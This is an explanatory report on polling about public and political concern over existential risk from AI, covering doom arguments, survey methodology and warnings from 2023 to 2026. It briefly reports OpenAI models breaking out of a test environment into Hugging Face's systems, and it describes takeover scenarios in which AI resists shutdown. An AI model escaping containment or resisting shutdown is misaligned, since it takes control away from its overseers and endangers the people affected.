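# How widely policymakers and the public share concern about existential risk from AI, and whether that explains the spread of doom arguments

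## What does it mean to be concerned about existential risk from AI?

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that artificial intelligence will kill all of humanity or permanently take away its control of the future. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the worry to the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 about machines coming to dominate people, and to the mathematician Alan Turing, who warned in 1950 that intelligent machines might eventually take over. For a long time afterwards, mainly a small number of philosophers, computer scientists and members of online forums discussed the risk. Since 2023, the heads of the largest AI companies, many prominent scientists and some politicians have spoken about it publicly, and pollsters now regularly ask ordinary people about it.

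The concept of existential risk comes from philosophy, where Nick Bostrom defines it as a threat of premature extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's potential. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counts extinction as one of four classes of existential risk; the others include a civilisation that survives but never recovers from a collapse. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, because the universe will run down, so extinction counts as a catastrophe only if it is premature. Besides extinction, the catastrophe usually discussed in the debate about AI is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people have no way to regain it. People might live on for a long time in such a world, but they would have no say in its future.

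A doom argument, sound or not, is an argument that advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe of this kind, or likely enough to demand drastic action. Most such arguments concern superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Kasirzadeh describes the two theses they commonly rest on. According to the orthogonality thesis, high intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very capable machine need not have goals that people would approve of. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, machines with very different goals would have reason to take some of the same steps to achieve those goals, such as gathering resources and stopping anyone from switching them off. In Bostrom's well-known example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips gets rid of people because they might turn it off and because their bodies contain usable material.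 People would be unable to stop such a machine if it were much cleverer than they are.

Sceptics reject different steps of this argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI. Of these, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly.

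In some doom arguments, even a very small probability of catastrophe is "likely enough", and Bostrom's arithmetic shows why. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each person lives about a century, there will be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>, then saves 10<sup>8</sup> lives in expectation, a hundred times as many as a policy that saves a million people for certain. Anyone who accepts the premises can think a catastrophe very improbable and still put its prevention first. The premises are contestable, especially the premise that a life counts the same whether or not the person already exists.

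Kasirzadeh also distinguishes a sudden takeover from a slower process in which AI wears down economies, politics and public trust until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. A person who tells a pollster that AI might destroy humanity may be thinking of either scenario, or may not have thought about either in detail.

Politicians' concern needs a separate term because their beliefs can turn directly into law. A decision-maker is someone whose office gives them direct influence over a state's AI policy. This includes presidents and national legislators, but not advisers, former ministers or city councillors. A strong threat view is a decision-maker's belief that AI has a real chance of causing extinction or permanent loss of human control, serious enough to change policy. Mentioning killer robots in a speech about jobs is not enough to show that a senator holds this view.

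### Four kinds of concern

Accounts of polls conflate four claims about the public: that people think an AI catastrophe is possible, that they give it a certain probability, that they worry about it, and that they want governments to make it their top priority. Some of these can easily be true of a person when others are not.

A pollster might ask Ruth, a nurse in Ohio, whether AI could end humanity. She says yes, because she can't see what would rule it out. She has never put a number on it, and when pressed she says 1%, mostly to get to the next question. She loses sleep over her son's rent, not AI, and would like Congress to spend its time on hospital staffing. A journalist could accurately report that Ruth believes AI could wipe out humanity, but readers wouldn't learn how likely she thinks it is, how much she worries about it, or what she wants Congress to work on.

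Ruth could have answered differently. She might put the chance at 20% and feel no dread, perhaps because she expects any disaster to come long after her death. She might feel a great deal of dread after a bad week of news and have no idea what probability to give. Or she might be calm, keep her estimate at 1%, and still want the government to make AI its top priority, because she thinks nobody should accept a 1% chance of everyone dying (this is Bostrom's reasoning without the billion years). She could even want strict controls on AI without believing in the catastrophe at all, because she distrusts the companies and would back any law that slowed them down. The only logical constraint on her answers is the weak one that, if she gives the catastrophe a probability above zero, she has to grant that it is possible.

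Experts' answers can also seem inconsistent. Field found that 77% of his respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but Field defined it more strictly, as AI that does better scientific research than the best human scientists. The two figures add up to 119%, so if the same people rated both statements, at least 19% agreed with both. These views are compatible, because a person can think that specialists should look into a danger and that everyone else can leave it alone for now.

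People often attach probabilities, the most exact-looking of the four measures, to different events. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and, separately, that he thought the chance was above 10% within the next decade, according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, gave 70%, but on the condition that there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a phrase that covers much besides extinction. Because these figures cover different outcomes and rest on different assumptions, they can't be averaged into an expert estimate.

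### How a poll works

Polls about AI can use two broad types of question. A rating question covers one risk alone, such as "How concerned are you that AI will end the human race?" A ranking question makes respondents choose between issues, such as "Which of these is the most important problem facing the country?" A respondent can tell a pollster that she is somewhat concerned about AI without weighing it against anything else, but to name it as the most important problem, she has to choose it over issues like hospitals and rent. Ranking questions therefore come closer to measuring salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, as distinct from what they believe about it. Neither type of question measures how likely respondents think an AI catastrophe is.

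Pollsters also have to decide whom to ask. For a probability sample, they draw people at random from the whole population, say from a list of postal addresses, so that everyone has a known chance of selection. This random selection lets them calculate a margin of error. For a proportion *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 1,000 people and a result of 50%, the margin is about 3 points either way, and 95 out of 100 such samples would land within that distance of the true figure. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

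The formula accounts only for random sampling error, not for bias from a slanted question or from people who hung up.

Random samples are expensive, so many pollsters use opt-in panels, which are pools of volunteers who answer online surveys, usually for small rewards. The pollster gives extra weight to groups that are scarce in the panel so that it resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. This works well if panel members think like other people of the same age and education. If they differ, for instance because they spend more time online and have read more about AI, a bigger panel won't fix the problem. Pollsters often publish a margin of error for these surveys anyway, but it relies on the assumption that panel members think like their peers, not on random sampling.

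Officials are harder to survey than the public, partly because there are so few of them. The US Congress has 535 voting members, and if 50 of them, chosen at random, answered a survey, the margin of error would still be about 13 points. In practice the respondents would not be a random sample, because busy people ignore surveys or hand them to an assistant, and politicians have reason to fear that a frank answer will leak. Nonresponse can leave a result very uncertain even among people with less to lose. Field emailed 1,090 people for his study, and about 10% replied. From the replies alone, the share of everyone he emailed who think researchers should be concerned could be anywhere from under a tenth to over nine tenths, depending on what the others believe. Researchers who study officials often survey staff, civil servants or local politicians instead, who are easier to reach but do not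 decide national policy. For national leaders, researchers have to rely mostly on public records such as speeches and signed statements, which are evidence of what those leaders were willing to say in public.

### The warnings from 2023 to September 2026

In March 2023, the signatories of an open letter asked for a six-month pause in AI development. According to TIME, some critics within the field replied that talk of an apocalypse distracted from harms AI companies were already causing. In May, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google so he could speak freely about the danger. He has put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

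On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and one sitting US congressman, Ted Lieu. The statement gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign it. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also cites a poll as a sign that the public was coming to share this view.

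A year later, in May 2024, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever left the company amid disputes over safety. Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, also left that month, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to The Daily Beast, more than 2,000 people, from AI scientists to the former White House strategist Steve Bannon, signed a call in autumn 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks, says the ban should last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril".

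The warnings gained a concrete example in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 28 July staff of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would require, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories by 2 August, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

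The letter does not mention extinction. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi, who supports the letter, thinks the drafters deliberately left the scale of the threat vague so that people could sign without endorsing a particular view of it. That probably helped the letter, but it makes the number of signatures a poor measure of how many AI workers expect a catastrophe. According to an early tally he quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's staff and 3% of OpenAI's had signed, and the employees who didn't sign may have had various reasons.

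On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports on posts in which he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and said that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several researchers at the companies backed him, and two more announced they were leaving.

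Four days later Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sharma (2026) notes in *From AI race to AI brakes* that in 2023 Amodei had seen little sense in slowing down, because the models of that time could not act coherently on their own, but that he now thought the situation "totally different". According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, he wanted companies to take enough time to make new models safe and outside evaluators to confirm it. He did not propose to stop training them. Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him within a day. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that many AI researchers share Coxon's fears in some form but others do not. President Trump called the warnings "a hoax".

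### Two questions

How many policymakers and members of the public are concerned about existential risk from AI? Does widespread concern explain why doom arguments became so prominent?

Knowing how many people worry about existential risk from AI doesn't tell us whether that worry explains the spread of doom arguments. Suppose a flawless poll had found in September 2026 that 60% of adults were worried about extinction from AI. That result would be equally consistent with at least three explanations. The public might have been uneasy all along, so that Coxon found an audience that was already worried. Three years of warnings from scientists and executives might have made people uneasy. Or AI systems that broke into other companies' computers might have alarmed researchers and the public largely independently. To choose between these explanations, we would need to know what people believed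 before each warning, whether those who heard it changed their minds more than those who didn't, and what else was happening at the time. A doom argument can also spread widely among engineers, donors and legislative staff while most voters have never heard it, and in that case even a perfect poll of the public wouldn't show how it spread.

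## How many people say AI could end humanity?

The share of Americans who think AI is likely to wipe out humanity, see a serious risk of it, or worry about it ranges from 27% to 73% across polls. Much of that range comes from differences in the questions. Two polls taken a few months apart can seem to show a surge or collapse in concern when the main change was the question, so measuring a trend requires asking similar samples the same question repeatedly. According to Our World in Data's *Data update*, long-run data of this kind on AI are rare. The best American series on extinction comes from the polling company YouGov.

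### YouGov's repeated question

On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the open letter asking for a six-month pause, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". It found that 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in all (YouGov, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023).

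The respondents had just answered a question about the pause that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have frightened some of them. To check this, YouGov polled 1,000 adult citizens within days, on 7–11 April. It first asked them about the end of humanity from any cause, and it let them answer that AI could not possibly bring it about. Again, 46% were concerned, while 10% thought the outcome impossible.

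The second poll also asked about eight other ways humanity might end. Two thirds of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons, and as many about a world war. More people were also concerned about pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%) than about AI, which ranked fifth of the nine. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, so it doesn't seem to take much worry for people to tell a poll they are "somewhat concerned".

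YouGov has since repeated the question at irregular intervals. These are the answers from waves with the same wording:

| Field dates | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 adult citizens | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
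| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

Concern had slipped a little by November 2023, when YouGov found 18% of respondents very concerned and 25% somewhat concerned. It reached its lowest point a year later (MarketingProfs, *How concerned are Americans about AI*). Concern was hardly different in March 2025 (YouGov, 2025) but had risen six points by the end of June (YouGov, 2025). In spring 2026, 18% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2026), almost exactly the same as three years before.

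Some of these changes are too small to distinguish from sampling error. YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.8 points for the 2026 wave, compared with 3.0 for a simple random sample of 1,099 people. The margin is wider because YouGov weighted the responses, counting some respondents as a twentieth of a person and others as five people, and a result that depends heavily on a few respondents is less certain. The weights had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.809, which multiplies the margin by √(1 + 0.809²), or about 1.29. For the difference between two waves of this size, the margin is √2 times larger still, or about 5.4 points.

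By that standard, the recovery from 36% to 45% is larger than chance would explain, and the rise from 37% to 43% is barely so. The differences between the last two waves, and between the first and the last, could be due to chance. These comparisons assume that YouGov's opt-in panel is representative, and they ignore any effect of earlier questions in the survey. In April 2023 this question was the third of three about AI, while in 2026 it followed more than two dozen, on subjects including deepfakes, job losses and the use of deadly force by the military.

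In the 2023, June 2025 and April 2026 rounds of the survey, between 16% and 19% of respondents chose the strongest answer, "very concerned", about AI ending the human race. In the 2026 round, 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes and 45% about AI replacing jobs.

A later YouGov article, *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, reports that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The overall share has therefore probably risen since 2023, unless people in the political middle have become much less worried.

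Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation, has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. In its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the more-concerned share is 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. It has barely moved since, and was 52% again in June 2026. General unease about AI therefore rose sharply between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. If fear of extinction rose then too, YouGov may have begun asking about it too late to record the increase.

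Surveys with random samples also suggest that general attitudes to AI held fairly steady up to the summer of 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which recruits its panel by probability sampling, interviewed the same 1,241 people in February–March and again in June–July. In the full samples for its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share expecting AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, a change well within sampling error. Individual answers were less steady than the total. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect consistency, so quite a few people changed their answers in each direction and the changes roughly cancelled out. None of the questions were about extinction. That subject is even less familiar, so people's answers on it may be no firmer.

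### Polls with other questions

Some pollsters ask only whether a catastrophe is possible, and get very high figures. In August 2023, YouGov found that 75% of Democratic voters and 78% of Republican voters believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race (WIOD, *Poll*, 2023). Someone who puts the chance at only 1% could give the same answer.

Answers about likelihood vary more. YouGov polled 1,770 adults online for Yahoo on 23–27 October 2025, according to Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025), and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. About seven months later, 27% of registered voters thought extinction from AI was likely, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in seven months.

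In the Yahoo poll, 61% also said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. If everyone rated both outcomes, at least 14% of the sample must have called both likely, since 61% and 53% add up to 114%. Doom arguments usually depend on machines much cleverer than people, so these respondents may have had something else in mind, such as AI-controlled weapons or people using AI to build a plague, or they may have taken "somewhat likely" to mean little more than "possible".

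Two other YouGov surveys asked questions similar to the repeated one, but their results don't belong in the same series. In February and March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI, and 41% were concerned. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 people to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Sixteen percent picked robots or AI, fewer than picked nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), pandemics (26%) or asteroids (22%).

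Public First, a London polling firm, questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, just after Coxon's resignation on the 8th and Amodei's essay on the 12th. Of those polled, 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Politico's summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, was that 63% say AI could destroy humanity one day.

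That description is fair as long as readers notice the word "could". More than a third of the 63% chose "moderate", which someone might reasonably choose if they thought the probability was 5%. If the 17% at the other end meant what they said, about one adult in six is far more pessimistic than Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the odds of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Public First gives a margin of error of 2.2 points, which matches the formula for a simple random sample of 2,064 people. Unlike YouGov's margin, it seems to include no allowance for weighting, so it probably makes the poll look slightly more precise than it is.

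CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a YouGov survey of 2,051 people on 16–18 September, in which most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. The question is closer to loss of control than to extinction, but it isn't specifically about either, since it also covers non-lethal harms such as a model draining people's bank accounts on its own.

The newest of these polls, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out on 30 September and found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, a higher total than Politico's. Of all respondents, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had found 80% concerned about AI in general, with the same 38% "very concerned". Some respondents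 may give much the same answer to any question about the dangers of AI, whether or not it mentions human survival.

| Field dates | Pollster | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2023 | YouGov | registered voters | whether AI could someday threaten the human race's existence | 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans said it could |
| 14–16 August 2025 | YouGov | 1,128 adult citizens | up to three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% included AI |
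| 23–27 October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | 1,770 adults | likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% likely |
| 18 February–1 March 2026 | YouGov | 2,177 adult citizens | concern that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% concerned |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico/Public First | 2,064 adults | size of the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
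| 16–18 September 2026 | CBS News/YouGov | 2,051 people | worry that AI will act on its own to harm people | most worried |
| released 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | adults nationwide | concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |

Each row in this table is based on a different question, and only the waves in YouGov's own series are suitable for measuring change. The 53% from October 2025 is about how likely people think the catastrophe is, the 63% from mid-September 2026 is mostly about whether there is a substantial risk, and the 73% from the end of that month is about how worried people are, so the three figures don't show that alarm was spreading quickly.

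The gap between YouGov's 45% in April and Quinnipiac's 73% in September could still reflect some real change, since between the two polls OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and the heads of the AI companies started calling for a slowdown. But YouGov's figures by ideology suggest that real change can't explain most of the gap. Only 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were worried in its latest wave, so the total could have reached 73% only if nearly everyone in the middle was worried and the middle was much larger than either of the other groups. The polls also differ in the share of people without an opinion, with 18% of YouGov's respondents unsure in April and only about 2% of Quinnipiac's giving no answer on the scale.

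### Party, age and use of AI

Until recently, Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about extinction from AI. Several polls from 2026 show a gap, though its size varies with the question.

| Date | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2023 | AI could someday threaten the human race's existence | 75% | 78% |
| August 2025 | AI is among the likeliest causes of extinction | 12% | 18% |
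| February–March 2026 | concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% |
| March–April 2026 | concerned that AI will end the human race | 52% | 48% |
| September 2026 | at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) |

The August 2025 figures differ from the others, perhaps mostly because respondents could choose only three options. Among Democrats, 56% chose climate change and 35% chose a pandemic, compared with 12% and 19% of Republicans. That left Democrats with fewer choices for AI, whatever they thought of it.

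The four-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in the spring of 2026 could easily be chance, because with 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans the margin of error for the difference is nearly ten points. Independents were less concerned than either party, at 38%, and 22% of them were unsure. In YouGov's later figures by ideology, concern was 17 points higher among liberals than among conservatives. Ideology and party differ, but they overlap enough to suggest that concern has grown mainly on the left.

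The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives Politico's answers separately for the two camps, using people's votes in 2024. The same share of each, 17%, thought it almost certain that AI would destroy humanity. The shares choosing "moderate" were also close, at 29% of Harris voters and 27% of Trump voters. Nearly all of the difference was in the "significant" category, which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose. (The Blaze's rounded figures add up to 72% and 61%, slightly more than the totals in the table.)

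The parties differ more on AI risks in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey from 18–21 September, found that 53% of Democrats call the risks very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans. In the same week, CBS News found little difference by party in worry that AI will act on its own to harm people. Republicans may be about as ready as Democrats to imagine AI turning on people but less inclined to rate the overall dangers as very serious, though this is only a guess because the two polls used different questions.

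Concern used to vary greatly with age. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. In the spring of 2026 the shares were 43% and 44%. The margin of error for each group is around eight points, but chance alone can't plausibly explain why a 30-point gap closed. So although the total is almost the same in 2023 and 2026, young people seem to have become much less worried and older people much more so.

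Part of the earlier age gap had little to do with AI. In 2023, 62% of young people were concerned about human extinction from any cause, compared with 29% of older people. The young were also more worried about asteroids and alien invasions, though worry about nuclear weapons and world war did not differ by age. The age gap has not vanished from every question. When YouGov asked for the most likely causes of extinction in August 2025, 21% of under-30s chose AI, compared with 11% of people aged 65 and over. That difference is just larger than chance would produce with groups of this size.

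In the spring of 2026, graduates and people without a degree were about equally likely to be concerned, at 43% and 46%. But 48% of graduates said they were not very or not at all concerned, against 32% of non-graduates, who were twice as likely to be unsure. Men and women were also about equally likely to be concerned, at 45% and 46%.

Surprisingly, concern was higher among people who used AI. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were about equally worried about nuclear weapons (70% and 69%), so frequent users weren't just more anxious about everything. MarketingProfs reports that in late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, versus 36% overall.

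The pattern is reversed for views of AI in general. In Annenberg's survey of June–July 2026, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 29% of heavy users, who had used it many times or almost every day. The two findings may differ because people who use AI a lot are more impressed by it, and so expect it to have larger effects, both good and bad. Or the 2023 figures may reflect age, since the under-30s were the most worried about extinction then and may also have made up many of the frequent users. The frequent users of April 2023 were also early adopters, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, so their views are a poor guide to those of the far larger group who use AI now.

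Having worked in tech seems to make little difference. In YouGov's survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in tech were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, compared with 41% of all respondents.

### Britain and China

YouGov's British series began well before the warnings of 2023. Like the American survey of August 2025, it lets people choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. In 2016, 5% of Britons chose robots or AI. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that the figure jumped ten points after six years of tracking. The American series has no earlier figures, so it can't show whether fear of extinction from AI rose sharply in 2023, but in Britain it clearly did. ChatGPT, the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement all came within about six months, so the timing alone doesn't single out any one of them as the cause.

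Even after such a rise, most Britons would have left AI off their list. In 2025, 16% of Americans chose it, whereas 43% had told YouGov two months earlier that they were concerned about AI ending the human race.

There is little direct polling about extinction in China. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned students at the country's two most prestigious universities for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. They collected 1,028 valid responses on 18–20 April 2024, 510 from Tsinghua University and 518 from Peking University. They recruited students through each university's "Treehole", an online platform open only to current students, and paid each a random sum between 3 and 20 yuan (about $0.42 to $2.80). To keep out bots and repeat respondents, they relied on the platforms' restricted access, IDs from the messaging service WeChat, and IP addresses.

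The students were mostly unworried. Asked how worried they were that "machines with AI could eventually pose a threat to the human race", 17% chose one of the two most worried answers, 64% chose one of the two least worried, and 19% were neutral or uncertain. Yet half of them thought AI would eventually be more intelligent than people. Most (80%) agreed that AI would do more good than harm.

Corvino and Li's student results are not quite comparable with the 60% of Americans under 30 who were concerned in April 2023, because the questions differed. Corvino and Li asked students about worry but reported the answers as agreement or disagreement that AI could pose an extinction-level threat. A student who thought the threat was possible but was not worried about it could have answered either way. Corvino and Li compared their result with a YouGov poll from a year earlier, in which 44% of Americans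 called extinction from AI at least somewhat likely. That poll asked about likelihood, which is different from both worry and possibility.

The gap looks smaller when people have to rank dangers. The Chinese students placed misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) last among the possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. American adults ranked it similarly in 2023, when the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question. The two groups seem to have differed more in how readily they admit to worry than in how they rank AI against other threats.

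In a separate question, the students ranked the risks of AI itself. Surveillance and loss of privacy received the most first-place votes (27%), and existential risk came second. When Corvino and Li added up all the rankings, existential risk dropped to third, behind misinformation. It can rank near the top of this list and last on the other because a student can think that nuclear war is far more likely than AI to end humanity, and still think that ending humanity would be among the worst things AI could do.

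The survey's results can't be generalized to China as a whole, as Corvino and Li warn. The respondents were Tsinghua and Peking students who chose to answer a paid questionnaire, and students there are young, live in Beijing and did exceptionally well in exams. Corvino and Li did not weight the sample because its split of 60% men and 40% women matched their estimate for the two universities, but neither university publishes the real figure. The students may also know more about AI than most Chinese people, and it is unclear which way that would push their answers. Their views are of some interest because many of them will go on to influential careers, but those views are weak evidence of what current policymakers think.

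Fear of the authorities may also have biased the answers. The survey was anonymous, but participants had to give a WeChat ID to get paid, and some may have preferred to sound positive about a technology that the government promotes. Corvino and Li think this affected their questions on regulation and on cooperation with the United States more than those on the technology itself. That seems reasonable, and a difference of more than forty points between the Chinese students and young Americans is hard to explain entirely by caution or translation. The students were probably less worried, but nobody can work out how much less from these two surveys.

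Data on general attitudes to AI in China are easier to find. Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) reports a survey by Edelman, a public relations firm, in which 54% of people in China embraced greater use of AI, compared with 17% in the United States. In a 2022 survey by the pollster Ipsos, cited by Corvino and Li, 78% of Chinese respondents and 35% of Americans thought the benefits of AI outweighed the drawbacks. These results fit the students' optimism, but they don't measure fear of extinction. Someone could welcome today's AI and still believe that a later version might get out of control. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, the Americans who used AI most were also the most likely to worry that it would end the human race.

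## Why do polls on the same subject give such different answers?

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, estimated that in April 2023 only 4% of American adults picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war. Three months later, 76% of American voters said AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* (2023). The 76% is the overall result of the 2023 YouGov survey in which Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answer.

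All the results in this table come from the first seven months of 2023, and opinion probably changed very little between polls. When Rethink Priorities asked people in June how much they worried about AI in their daily lives, the answers were nearly the same as in April. But the questions that produced the 4% and the 76% have little in common. The Monmouth University result comes from a list of polls that AI Impacts, a research group, keeps online.

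| Month | Pollster | Subject of the question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | Rethink Priorities | single likeliest cause of human extinction | 4% chose AI |
| April | Rethink Priorities | extinction from AI within 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| April | Rethink Priorities | extinction from AI within 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| April | YouGov | extinction from AI, no time limit | 44% very or somewhat likely |
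| April | YouGov | concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| January | Monmouth University | worry about AI as an existential threat | 55% worried |
| June | Rethink Priorities | Center for AI Safety's sentence | 59% agreed |
| July | AI Policy Institute/YouGov | Center for AI Safety's sentence | 70% agreed |
| July | AI Policy Institute/YouGov | whether AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence | 76% said it could |

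### The same beliefs, four headlines

Wording alone can change a poll's result considerably. Suppose 1,000 people each have a fixed view of how likely AI is to cause human extinction this century, and how likely nuclear war is to do so.

| People | Chance of extinction from AI | Chance of extinction from nuclear war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 130 | 0% | 5% |
| 320 | 1% | 5% |
| 150 | 15% | 20% |
| 100 | 15% | 10% |
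| 260 | 30% | 40% |
| 40 | 60% | 20% |

Suppose four pollsters interview the same 1,000 people, who all answer truthfully and don't change their minds between interviews. The first pollster asks whether AI could cause human extinction this century. 870 people say yes, and the headline is "87% say AI could wipe out humanity". The second asks whether the chance is at least one in ten. 550 say yes, and the headline is "Most people see a serious risk from AI". The third asks whether AI or nuclear war is the likelier cause of extinction. Only 140 choose AI, and the headline is "Six in seven fear nuclear war more than AI", although the question was about likelihood, not fear. The fourth asks whether AI is more likely than not to cause extinction. Only 40 say yes, and the headline is "96% don't expect AI to end humanity".

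### Possible, likely, and likely by when

In its June 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was about 15%, and the mean was 26% because some people gave very high numbers. A journalist could therefore cite the same poll to report that the average American sees a one-in-four chance of extinction, or that the most common view is that it almost certainly won't happen.

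Only 13% put the chance at exactly zero. The other 87% should say yes if a pollster asks whether AI "could" wipe out humanity, and 76% did say something like this to the AI Policy Institute. That 76% is about what one would expect even if many people think the danger is remote.

A poll question's time limit affects the answer because yearly risk accumulates. Someone who thinks AI has a 0.3% chance of wiping out humanity in any given year, for as long as people exist, should put the chance at 1 − 0.997<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%, over ten years, 14% over fifty years and 95% over a thousand. With no time limit, even someone who considers the yearly risk this low should answer "very likely".

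In Rethink Priorities' April poll, the share who thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely rose from 9% to 22% when the period was extended from ten years to fifty. YouGov's figure in the same month was 44%, with no time limit. Some of the gap between 22% and 44% may be due to the answer options, since YouGov counted people who said "somewhat likely".

### Rating and ranking

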